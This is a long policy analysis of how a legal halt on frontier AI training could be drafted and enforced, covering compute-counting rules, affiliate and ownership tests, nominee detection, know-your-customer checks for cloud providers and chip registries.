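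Civil rules can reach further back. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a statute does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax amendment that reached back about fourteen months, partly because the period was modest. A look-back of about a year therefore seems defensible if the wording is explicit and the consequences are civil. A five-year look-back would be riskier, and with either length owners might claim compensation for property they could no longer use. None of these cases concerned AI, and other countries have their own limits. The European Convention on Human Rights also bars retroactive criminal punishment.

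The safest design is probably to penalise only conduct after the effective date, such as failing to declare hardware, and to use the look-back only to decide whose hardware it is.

### Existing hardware and unfinished training runs

A rule that exempts existing hardware rewards whoever bought the most beforehand. Scher and colleagues propose moving existing chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later allow fewer visits. Early buyers would keep their chips but lose most of their advantage. This would require an inspectorate able to monitor a very large number of lawful machines from the start.

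Whatever the rule allows owners to do with their chips, it should require them to declare their holdings as of the announcement date and as of the effective date, and to name the recipient of any chips they transferred in between. If a developer reports selling 5,000 chips, the buyer's declaration should list the same 5,000. A declaration that covers only the effective date would not show the transfer.

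Unfinished training runs create a similar problem. If the law lets developers complete any run already under way, they will start very large ones just before it takes effect. Ordering them to stop need not waste the work already done, because developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume from them. It matters more whether the rule counts computation done before it took effect. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a run has already used 8 × 10^25. If earlier computation counts, the developer has 2 × 10^25 left. If the count restarts at zero, the finished model could reach a total of 1.8 × 10^26 without breaking the rule.

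California's SB 53 already covers developers who have begun a run. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it applies to those who have trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model. A halt could use similar wording. It would also need to limit further training of finished models, as the MIRI draft does by banning fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. (Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing model.)

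Counting rules help little if a developer finishes a dangerous model before the announcement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governance would then have to focus on inference, and measures specific to training would matter less. A statute that covered only training would leave officials without the powers they needed most.

### Models, developers and affiliates

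A rule can apply to any model above a threshold, whoever trains it. This helps against organisations that prepare early, because a new company with no history falls under the rule as soon as its model crosses the threshold. But in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argue that models are the wrong thing to regulate.

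They first argue that training computation has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models of this type also improve when they use more computation on each question, which a training threshold does not count.

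Training computation is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that a developer restarts from a checkpoint. Developers would have a reason to favour whichever answer kept them just below the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid some of these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would discourage developers from looking for those abilities.

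They would regulate the companies instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties would apply to all of the company's activities, including how it protects secret algorithms, and officials would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Counting planned spending brings in new companies, which have no spending from the previous year. But a company can easily deny having plans, so officials would need to look at its budgets, chip orders and electricity contracts.

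A developer could try to avoid the rule by spreading its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for a company's obligations, labour law can treat several businesses as one employer, and banking law has tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This is persuasive for well-known developers, but less so for a foreign fund or a new company whose link to a developer is hidden. Litigation is also slow, as the EuroChem case showed. Legislators would do better to set out the treatment of affiliates in the statute than to wait years for a court to decide it.

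Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that their approach covers too few organisations. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many of the developers will spend far less than $1 billion, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. The objection is even stronger against a halt, which they were not designing for. Rahman's estimate of $31 million of hardware for 10^25 FLOP is about 3 per cent of their spending trigger. It would be sensible to base licensing and reporting duties on company size, but to apply an outright prohibition to everyone.

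*California SB 53* (2025) shows how to include related companies. It defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", and says this control may be exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", which lets officials follow a chain of holding companies to its end. The definition sets no minimum shareholding. This makes it harder to evade by adjusting ownership percentages, but leaves more room for argument about what control means.

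SB 53 uses this definition for a limited purpose. Mayer Brown explains that some duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer therefore cannot avoid those duties by moving its sales into a sister company. But an affiliate clause for revenue does not add up the computation of several companies, so a halt would need a separate clause to do that.

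### Adding computation together

Suppose three affiliates each use 4 × 10^25 FLOP under a rule with a limit of 10^26. None exceeds the limit alone, but together they use 1.2 × 10^26. Whether the rule should add the figures depends on what the affiliates did and what the limit is for.

| What the three companies did | Treatment under a limit for each model | Treatment under a limit for each developer |
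|---|---|---|
| Trained the same model one after another | Add: 1.2 × 10^26 | Add |
| Trained parts or copies of the same model together | Add: 1.2 × 10^26 | Add |
| Used two models to produce training data for a third | Add if the rule counts the whole project | Add |
| Trained three unrelated models | Do not add: 4 × 10^25 each | Add |

If the limit applies to each developer, officials must establish that the companies are under common control or working together before adding their figures. If it applies to each model, they must also establish that all the computation contributed to the same model. Three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP are not equivalent to one model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, even if they have the same owner. In either case, officials must check that no computation is counted twice, for example because one company carried out a run for another and both companies reported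 it.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the computation a developer uses in a project. This includes training a "teacher" model whose outputs help to train another, as well as work on experimental versions that the developer abandons. To show the danger of counting too narrowly, they cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out R1, the more powerful model that served as its teacher. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, and would require itemised reports that an auditor could check.

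They also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. This definition covers the three affiliates if they have a contract, but an organisation trying to evade the rule may avoid signing one. A statute should therefore also cover informal cooperation, which officials could show with evidence of shared engineers, common funding or the transfer of model files.

If the companies train one model in sequence, the third company crosses the limit halfway through its run, after adding 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the 8 × 10^25 already used. It might claim that it did not know the model's history. That excuse would be much harder to believe if each company had to record the computation used so far and pass the record on with the model.

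Casper and colleagues also exclude the computation behind freely downloadable models that a developer builds on, because counting it for every such model would be impractical. But a developer could then publish a half-trained model of its own and continue training the public copy with the count at zero. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators still count the computation behind anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the new project began. Six months may be too short for a halt that legislators have debated for a year or more, so the period should go back at least to the date the halt was announced.

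Legislators could also make the aggregation easier to prove by presuming that affiliates' runs belong to one project unless the companies show otherwise. Affiliates usually have the records and officials do not, so the presumption seems fair for licensing decisions and perhaps for civil fines, but it would be a weak basis for a prison sentence. It could also be unfair to an investment fund that controls three competing AI companies, though those companies should be able to show separate staff, code and data without much trouble.

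### Registering memory as well as speed

Proposed limits on hardware usually count only how fast the chips can calculate. Training also requires memory to hold the model, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site using them can stay below a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and still hold a larger model than 16 H100s could. This helps anyone training across many small sites, because if a model is too big for one site, they must either split it between sites and exchange much more data over slow connections, or train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient.

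Rahman therefore proposes that owners register any cluster that has more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes. In Rahman's simulation, this reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to about 91 billion. The evader then needs about five times as many sites to produce a model of equal quality, and developing a 10^25 FLOP model costs about 50% more.

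The increase in cost from about $31 million to perhaps $46 million would not stop a determined developer. The extra sites are more important, because each one adds purchase records and technicians who might report the operation. Like Rahman's other results, these figures are extrapolations, so they are better evidence that memory matters than of how much it matters.

Rahman considers the burden on other users low because ordinary research workstations and many servers fall below the limit. However, Rahman's discussion of this burden refers to clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more of memory, about three times the proposed limit, so a legislator would have to settle the figure first. A laboratory with eight newer chips in one place would also have to register. By the specifications that Rahman lists for Nvidia's GB200 systems, eight such chips have about 1,536 gigabytes and would exceed both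 the memory and speed limits.

### The hardwired pause

The rules so far are meant to control what people do with chips that can train models. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which would replace those chips with ones that practically cannot train models. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the proposal to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making training-capable chips and instead make inference-only chips, which specialise in running finished models and restrict some of the operations needed for training. The chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

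One version would build an approved model permanently into the chip. Such chips already exist, as Fithian, Holliday and a colleague note in Mint, but developers replace their models so often that there has been little reason to buy them. As production of inference-only chips grew, owners would phase out the older hardware. Governments could enforce the change through the supply chain, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and ASML depends on a single German firm for mirrors.

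This approach would defeat many of the arrangements described earlier. A nominee owner or a chain of shell companies gains little from holding chips that cannot train a competitive model, and dividing the chips among small sites doesn't help.

The transition is the main difficulty. Until the new chips have replaced the old ones, the pause depends on finding and monitoring existing hardware, and ending production would make any hidden stock more valuable. Fithian argues that expensive equipment leaves long paper trails, partly because businesses declare it to reduce their taxes. He also argues that a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide. By his estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months. This second argument weakens over a ten-year pause as algorithms improve, and tax records show that a company bought chips but not where they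 are now. The Mint article accepts that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census, and Fithian says the tools for verifying how chips are used still need work.

A second objection is that inference-only chips leave existing models in use, and some of those may become more capable when they spend more computation on each task. Restricting the chips to approved models would help only if the approval process accounted for these gains. A model built permanently into a chip would also be hard to correct if someone found a dangerous fault after manufacture. The developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists, as the Mint article acknowledges, unless governments regulated them.

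Politics may be harder than any of this. The ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has. A national legislature acting alone could slow the supply of training-capable chips for a while, but it could not expect the plan's full effect.

### Who pays for broad drafting

A strict hardware limit would affect universities early. Teri Olle testified at a California legislative hearing, recorded by CalMatters, that Stanford had about 300 specialised AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million, or 6,000 times as many. If Stanford's chips were H100s in one place, they would still exceed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents many times over. Whether the burden is reasonable depends on the training threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 300 H100s would take about three months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but about 26 years to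 reach 10^26. Legislators therefore have some reason to monitor a university if they choose the lower limit, but very little if they choose the higher one. The hardwired-pause researchers suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

Small firms have fewer lawyers and less money to spend on compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's amendments to SB 53 added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, describes frontier rules that cover ordinary developers as a "compliance tax" and warns that badly drawn definitions can also leave out risky systems. A revenue exemption makes sense for reporting duties, but in a halt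 it would create an opening for a pre-positioned organisation, because a new research company may have no revenue. Small firms could instead have shorter forms and free advice while remaining under the same prohibition.

Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a stricter test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think an intervention should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. They also worry that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. A general halt would probably not pass their test, but some supporting clauses could pass more easily, particularly a duty to declare large chip holdings and keep records of transfers.

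Look-back and affiliate clauses would also burden companies that restructure for ordinary reasons. A bank may hesitate to lend against chips if a regulator could later attribute them to a previous owner, and a failing developer may be unable to sell its data centre. One remedy is to let the parties to a large sale notify the regulator, which would then have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object. If it did not object, the look-back clause would no longer apply to that sale unless the parties had lied or withheld important facts. The regulator would need enough staff to review these filings, most of which would probably arrive during the notice period. A minimum size for notified sales would keep the number manageable, provided that officials add together repeated sales between the same parties.

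## Finding out who owns and controls an organisation

A clause that adds affiliates' chips or computation together works only if officials can identify the affiliates. An investigator usually starts with one company's name, perhaps from a chip supplier's delivery records, and has to find out who makes its decisions.

### From a company's name to the people behind it

Investigators usually start with the official company registry. An entry normally gives the date of formation, the registered address, the directors and, in some countries, the shareholders. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, does not publish shareholders' names. The investigator should get the whole filing history, because a former director or an old company name may appear only there. Public notices of secured loans also help, because a lender that takes chips as security normally files one naming itself and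 the borrower.

A shared address is weak evidence that companies have the same owner or are under common control, because agents who form companies often provide the address as well. A single building in Wilmington, Delaware, has been the legal address of more than 200,000 companies.

The investigator then follows the ownership chain. If a shareholder is a company, the investigator looks up that company's owners, and repeats this until the chain reaches people. The chain may instead end at a trust, a foundation or a company registered in a country that keeps owners' names secret. The investigator still needs to find the missing names, but their absence doesn't prove wrongdoing, since many investment funds lawfully keep their investors confidential. The investigator should also record the date of each link, because a company's owner may have changed since the government announced the rule.

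Shares do not always bring control, which can also depend on who can appoint the directors, veto the budget or buy the company back under an option. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, for example, its non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent of the company but kept the power to appoint its board. The company had no majority shareholder, so looking for one would not have shown who controlled it. OpenAI's arrangement was lawful and public, but a developer could separate ownership from control in the same way without disclosing it.

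Finally, the investigator compares the paperwork with how the company operates. Funding records show who paid for the hardware or guaranteed the loan. Staff records may show that a group of engineers moved together from a developer and still report to the same managers. The lease and electricity contract show who agreed to pay for the premises, and customer contracts show who gets the computing power. If the declared owner appears in none of these records, someone else may well be running the company.

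Checking for a second, independent warning sign can make suspicions much more accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 companies own AI hardware and that nominees secretly hold 20 of them. A warning sign, such as an owner with no experience of computing, appears in 80 per cent of the nominee companies and 5 per cent of the honest ones. An investigator relying on that sign alone would suspect 16 nominee companies and 499 honest ones, so only about 3 per cent of the suspicions would be right. Requiring a second, unrelated sign that was equally reliable would leave about 13 nominee companies and 25 honest ones, so about a third of the suspicions would be right. The second sign would help much less if both signs came from the same event, such as a hurried sale.

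### The main legal tests

Anti-money-laundering laws try to identify a company's beneficial owners, usually with an ownership threshold of about 25 per cent. Under the regulations that implement the US Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is a person who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Senior officers have substantial control, and so does anyone who can appoint most of the board or strongly influence important decisions. Options to acquire shares count as ownership, so a seller who keeps the right to buy a company back can still count as an owner. EU law also combines a 25 per cent ownership threshold with a test for control by other means.

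Investigators who checked only the ownership percentage would miss five relatives who each own 20 per cent and always vote together. Investigators would need the control test to identify whoever leads the group.

Sanctions law addresses a different question, whether a freeze on one person's property should extend to a company. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) extends it to any company in which "blocked" persons, whose property the United States has frozen, together own 50 per cent or more, so two blocked persons with 25 per cent each are enough. Control alone does not trigger the rule, according to OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)*, though OFAC can still sanction such a company by name.

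The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, modelled on OFAC's test, extends export restrictions from listed companies to the foreign companies they own.

| Test | Purpose | Ownership threshold | Does control count? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owner | Identify the people behind a company | About 25 per cent for each person | Yes | Applies in the EU; in the United States, registry reporting covers only some foreign companies |
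| OFAC's 50 per cent rule | Extend a freeze on property | 50 per cent for all blocked persons together | Not automatically | In force |
| Affiliates Rule | Extend export restrictions | 50 per cent for all listed owners together | Not automatically | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### Two ways to count a stake

These thresholds can produce different results for the same company, depending on how officials count indirect stakes. Suppose person A owns 10 per cent of company C directly and 60 per cent of company B, which owns 50 per cent of C.

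The simplest way to measure ownership is to multiply the stakes along the chain. A owns 60 per cent of B, which owns 50 per cent of C, so A indirectly owns 30 per cent of C. Adding A's direct stake of 10 per cent brings the total to 40 per cent, which is roughly A's share of any profits that C pays out. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, generally uses this method to measure ownership but has a separate test for control.

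OFAC treats B's whole stake in C as A's, because A owns at least half of B. A therefore has 60 per cent of C: 50 per cent through B and 10 per cent directly. If A were a blocked person, OFAC's rule would freeze C, whereas a 50 per cent rule that multiplied the stakes would miss it. OFAC's method better reflects how companies work, since someone with 60 per cent of B can normally decide how B votes all its shares in C. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) explains that the Affiliates Rule passes ownership down a chain in the same way.

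However, OFAC's method has a strict cut-off at 50 per cent. If A held only 49 per cent of B, OFAC would count none of the shares B owns as A's.

| A's stake in B | A's stake in C by multiplying | A's stake in C by OFAC's method |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 49 per cent | 34.5 per cent | 10 per cent |

A small sale can therefore change the result completely. An AI statute could reduce this problem by calculating the stake both ways, using the higher figure, and adding a control test. Officials could also look for stakes just below a threshold and ask who bought the shares that were sold to bring them there.

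OFAC's rules already deal partly with late sales. If blocked persons sell enough shares to fall below 50 per cent, the company is no longer automatically blocked, but anyone dealing with it should check that the sale was genuine. Property that an American bank or company had already frozen stays frozen until OFAC releases it or takes the owner off the sanctions list. Officials enforcing a halt could treat chips similarly. Once they had attributed hardware to a developer, they would keep counting it towards that developer's total until they approved its sale.

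### The Affiliates Rule

Before the Affiliates Rule, exporters could generally supply a blacklisted company's foreign subsidiary if the subsidiary was legally separate and not itself listed. The rule closed this gap on 29 September 2025. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent would together bring a third company under the restrictions. Board seats or management rights alone would not, and the rule excludes American companies even if a listed company owns them. The same exclusion would defeat a domestic halt, though it may make sense in export law.

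The rule also made exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers. If an exporter knows that a listed company holds a stake but cannot find out how large it is, the exporter must settle the question, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) adds that shared board members or other signs of control call for further checks even when the stake is below 50 per cent.

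The full rule applied for only six weeks. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, suspended it on 10 November 2025, in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless the bureau acts again. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS has not said whether it will change the rule's text, and exporters must still investigate a partial stake during the suspension.

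The rule restricted listed companies for six weeks, and by January they will have had more than fifteen months to study it. When it came out, a trade lawyer quoted in Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* expected some to restructure and predicted that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue". It is unclear whether any have restructured, but a researcher could find out by comparing ownership records from September 2025 with those from January 2027. If an unusual number of stakes had fallen to just below 50 per cent, that would be some of the best evidence yet on how companies use a notice period. Some of those sales would be genuine, because a subsidiary whose suppliers will soon need licences has good reason to look for a new owner.

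### Why share counts miss nominees

These calculations work only if the recorded shareholder is the real owner. If A gave the 60 per cent stake in B to a friend who followed A's instructions, both methods would count only A's direct 10 per cent of C. The beneficial-owner test should still identify A, because it includes control, but only if someone reports the arrangement truthfully or an investigator discovers it.

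In several such cases, OFAC has asked whether a blocked person kept an interest in the property, whatever the share register showed. Three involve Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian businessman whom the United States sanctioned in April 2018. In June 2022, OFAC blocked a Delaware trust that held more than $1 billion for him through what the office called "a complex series of legal structures and front persons".

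In June 2025 OFAC, the US sanctions office, fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture-capital firm, about $216 million for managing investments for Suleiman Kerimov, who was under US sanctions. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked because Kerimov owned less than half of it. But GVA's senior managers had dealt with Kerimov and his nephew in person, and OFAC concluded that they knew he still had an interest. That December IPI Partners, a Chicago private-equity firm, settled a similar case for about $11.5 million. IPI had received written assurances that its investor was not acting for a sanctioned person, but IPI's employees knew where the money came from.

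Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026), which describes these cases, also summarises OFAC's March 2026 guidance on sham transactions. The warning signs include a price that makes no commercial sense, a transfer to a relative or close associate, a needlessly complicated structure, evasive answers, a former owner who stays involved, and a transfer made close to the date of the sanctions, as in the EuroChem case. Timing would be a less useful sign during the notice period before an AI halt, because many honest companies would also be selling hardware or reorganising then.

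In the GVA and IPI cases, much of the evidence came from what the firms' own people knew. An AI regulator could therefore ask a company's lenders, landlord and chip supplier who negotiated with them and whose approval they waited for. A nominee may find it harder to answer a supplier's technical questions about a cluster than to sign a contract convincingly.

These cases have the same selection bias as the historical ones, so they are weak evidence of how often investigators find nominees. Three of them concern the same wealthy man, and OFAC blocked his trust more than four years after it sanctioned him. There seems to be no good estimate of what proportion of nominee arrangements go undetected.

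### How well registers work

A beneficial-ownership register is meant to save investigators much of this work by requiring companies to name the people who own or control them. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reported in 2022 that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 per cent met its standard for making them work in practice. That year it tightened its rules to require nominees either to disclose whom they act for or to hold a licence. Friends who are helping to hide an owner have a strong reason to ignore this requirement, even though honest professional nominees will comply.

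The best experimental evidence comes from *Global Shell Games*, a study by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 incorporation agents in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random to measure how the agents responded to different customers. Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper proof of identity, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all.

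Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling agents what the international rules required made little difference, but offering to pay extra for secrecy made them noticeably less likely to ask for documents. An AI regulator should therefore not assume that someone has checked a company's owners just because the company is from a well-regarded country.

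The emails date from more than a decade ago, and many countries have since tightened their rules. The study also measured only whether agents asked for documents. A nominee can supply a genuine passport, so even an agent who checked every customer's identity could register a nominee as the owner.

The United States has since moved away from a general register. Companies began reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which it estimated were more than 99 per cent of those originally covered. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report, but they need not name American owners. The register would therefore contain nothing about a new Delaware company that a developer had set up to hold its chips. Investigators may still be able to get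 the owners' names from banks, which must identify the owners of most companies that open accounts.

### The case for privacy

The Treasury presented the exemption as relief for small businesses. That argument had some merit, because a general register collects personal details about millions of people who own restaurants or rental property in order to find a small number of criminals.

Publishing those details creates further risks. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened national ownership registers to the public. One claimant in the case, which came from Luxembourg, argued that publication would expose him and his family to dangers such as kidnapping and blackmail. The court accepted that preventing money laundering could justify serious interference with privacy, but held that access for everyone went further than strictly necessary. Luxembourg and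 several other countries quickly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive now gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists.

The ruling did not stop public authorities from using the registers, so an AI regulator could still search them if the law included it among those authorities. But the regulator would lose some help from outside investigators. Journalists, for example, were the first to name Melnichenko's successor at EuroChem, and C4ADS traced chip purchases through public records.

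Privacy deserves particular weight in an AI regime because a public list of who holds valuable chips, and where, would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Legislators could require ownership reports only from organisations that hold or rent hardware above a threshold. This would affect far fewer people than a general register, and most of them would run businesses large enough to bear the cost. The regulator could keep the reports confidential, log every search and share information with journalists case by case.

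### Know-your-customer checks for computing providers

An organisation that rents computing power may never appear in records of chip owners, but the provider at least knows who pays the bill. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require providers to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computation, an idea taken from banking. Providers would also keep records and report customers who matched profiles the government considered high-risk.

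The threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill. The month-long run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s described earlier would be billed as about 7.2 million chip-hours. Unlike an exporter, who cannot recall a chip, a provider can also cut off a customer at any time.

If the scheme covered only rentals, it would miss many of the largest developers, which have their own data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies could keep similar records of their internal use. They also want providers to cooperate to prevent evasion. A developer that rented from three providers through three affiliates would look like three customers, so the regulator would have to combine the reports and know which customers had the same owner. Requiring one identification number for each company would make the matching easier, though it would not expose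 a nominee.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers, who would secure AI systems against theft and attack, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules by refusing service. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, and measure the computation used, mostly with information they already have. Providers cannot currently verify more detailed facts, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. There is also no reliable way yet to distinguish training from inference when a customer deliberately disguises the work.

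Both papers argue that such checks can protect customers' privacy, since providers already collect usage data for billing. This is fairly convincing for checks on how much computation a customer uses, but less so for checks on ownership, because a provider may never have needed to know who owns or controls a customer that pays on time, and the customer may not want a government to know.

The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would have done little against domestic evasion of a halt. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, and the department does not appear to have issued a final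 rule since.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The House then voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend export law to rented computing, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and punish violations. It had not become law by mid-November, and if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

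BIS went ahead without it. The rule of 19 November that requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia and other countries also restricts remote access, which American rules had generally permitted. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company, or one with a Chinese ultimate parent, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, but less than six weeks to reach the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

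The customer checks go further than the 50 per cent rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Suppliers therefore can no longer use ignorance as a defence, and a data centre that wants American chips has a commercial reason to investigate its customers.

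The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that share work across several sites have to count those sites together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting work between them. If a data centre begins serving a restricted company after delivery, it needs authorisation even if it played no part in the original export. Data centres already serving a restricted company have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

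It is too early to know how well these checks work. A data centre may have trouble tracing customers who come through resellers, and some honest customers will lose access because their investors want to stay anonymous. The checks also depend on what customers disclose, so a convincing nominee could still pass them.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law authorises every part of the rule. Legislators drafting a halt could avoid this dispute by expressly covering rented computing and letting the regulator demand ownership information from providers. They would also need to cover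 domestic customers, unlike the November rule, which applies only to foreign data centres and companies from restricted countries.

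## Finding undeclared computing hardware

Ownership and customer checks start from a company that officials already know about, but an organisation that prepared in advance may also hold chips that nobody has declared. The cheapest way to look for these is to count the chips already made, track new ones from the factory, and search for buildings that might house them only if some are unaccounted for.

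### The chip registry and its starting inventory

A chip registry is an official record of each covered chip's serial number, owner, location and transfers. Officials build the starting inventory by matching the serial numbers in owners' declarations with those in the sales reported by manufacturers and distributors.

In a hypothetical example, manufacturers report delivering one million covered chips to a country. Owners declare 960,000, and export and disposal records account for another 20,000 and 10,000 respectively. The remaining 10,000 chips are only 1 per cent of the total, but if they were H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

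Chips may be missing from the registry for innocent reasons, such as unsold stock in a warehouse, mistyped serial numbers, or broken chips that someone threw away before the law required a record. Officials can ask the first buyer of each missing chip where it went, then ask the next holder. Tracing chips this way should shrink a gap that has innocent causes. If the missing chips keep leading back to the same few buyers, officials should investigate. The registry also needs a rule for scrapped chips, such as witnessed destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken.

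Public data give some idea of how complete an inventory could be. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, but not to particular companies. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Most of the 4.5 million chips with no identified owner probably belong to ordinary businesses that outside researchers had no way to identify, so the figure is not a count of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving perhaps a million. Some of the 15.7 million chips with known owners could also go undeclared, because a company whose purchases are public can still leave some of them out of its declaration. Knowing who owns these chips also doesn't reveal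 where they are. Epoch AI identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total, about 3 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the million unexplained H100-equivalents as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a million in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts, which would be hard to miss, and 1 per cent of that number would be enough for the month-long run in the example. Public estimates will never be precise to within 1 per cent. An official registry might come much closer, because a regulator can compel companies to hand over sales records.

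### Following new chips

New chips are easier to account for because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which officials follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. The officials would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory they could not track.

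Officials could also check the companies' figures against one another. Each model of AI chip needs a known amount of memory, so if the memory makers sold enough for 120,000 chips but the packaging plants reported only 100,000, the companies should be able to explain the difference.

Lowering a compute threshold doesn't make tracking much harder, because officials track each chip individually. Thieves might still steal a small batch in transit, which would matter more under a low threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that even a future one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which are far more numerous and much harder to track.

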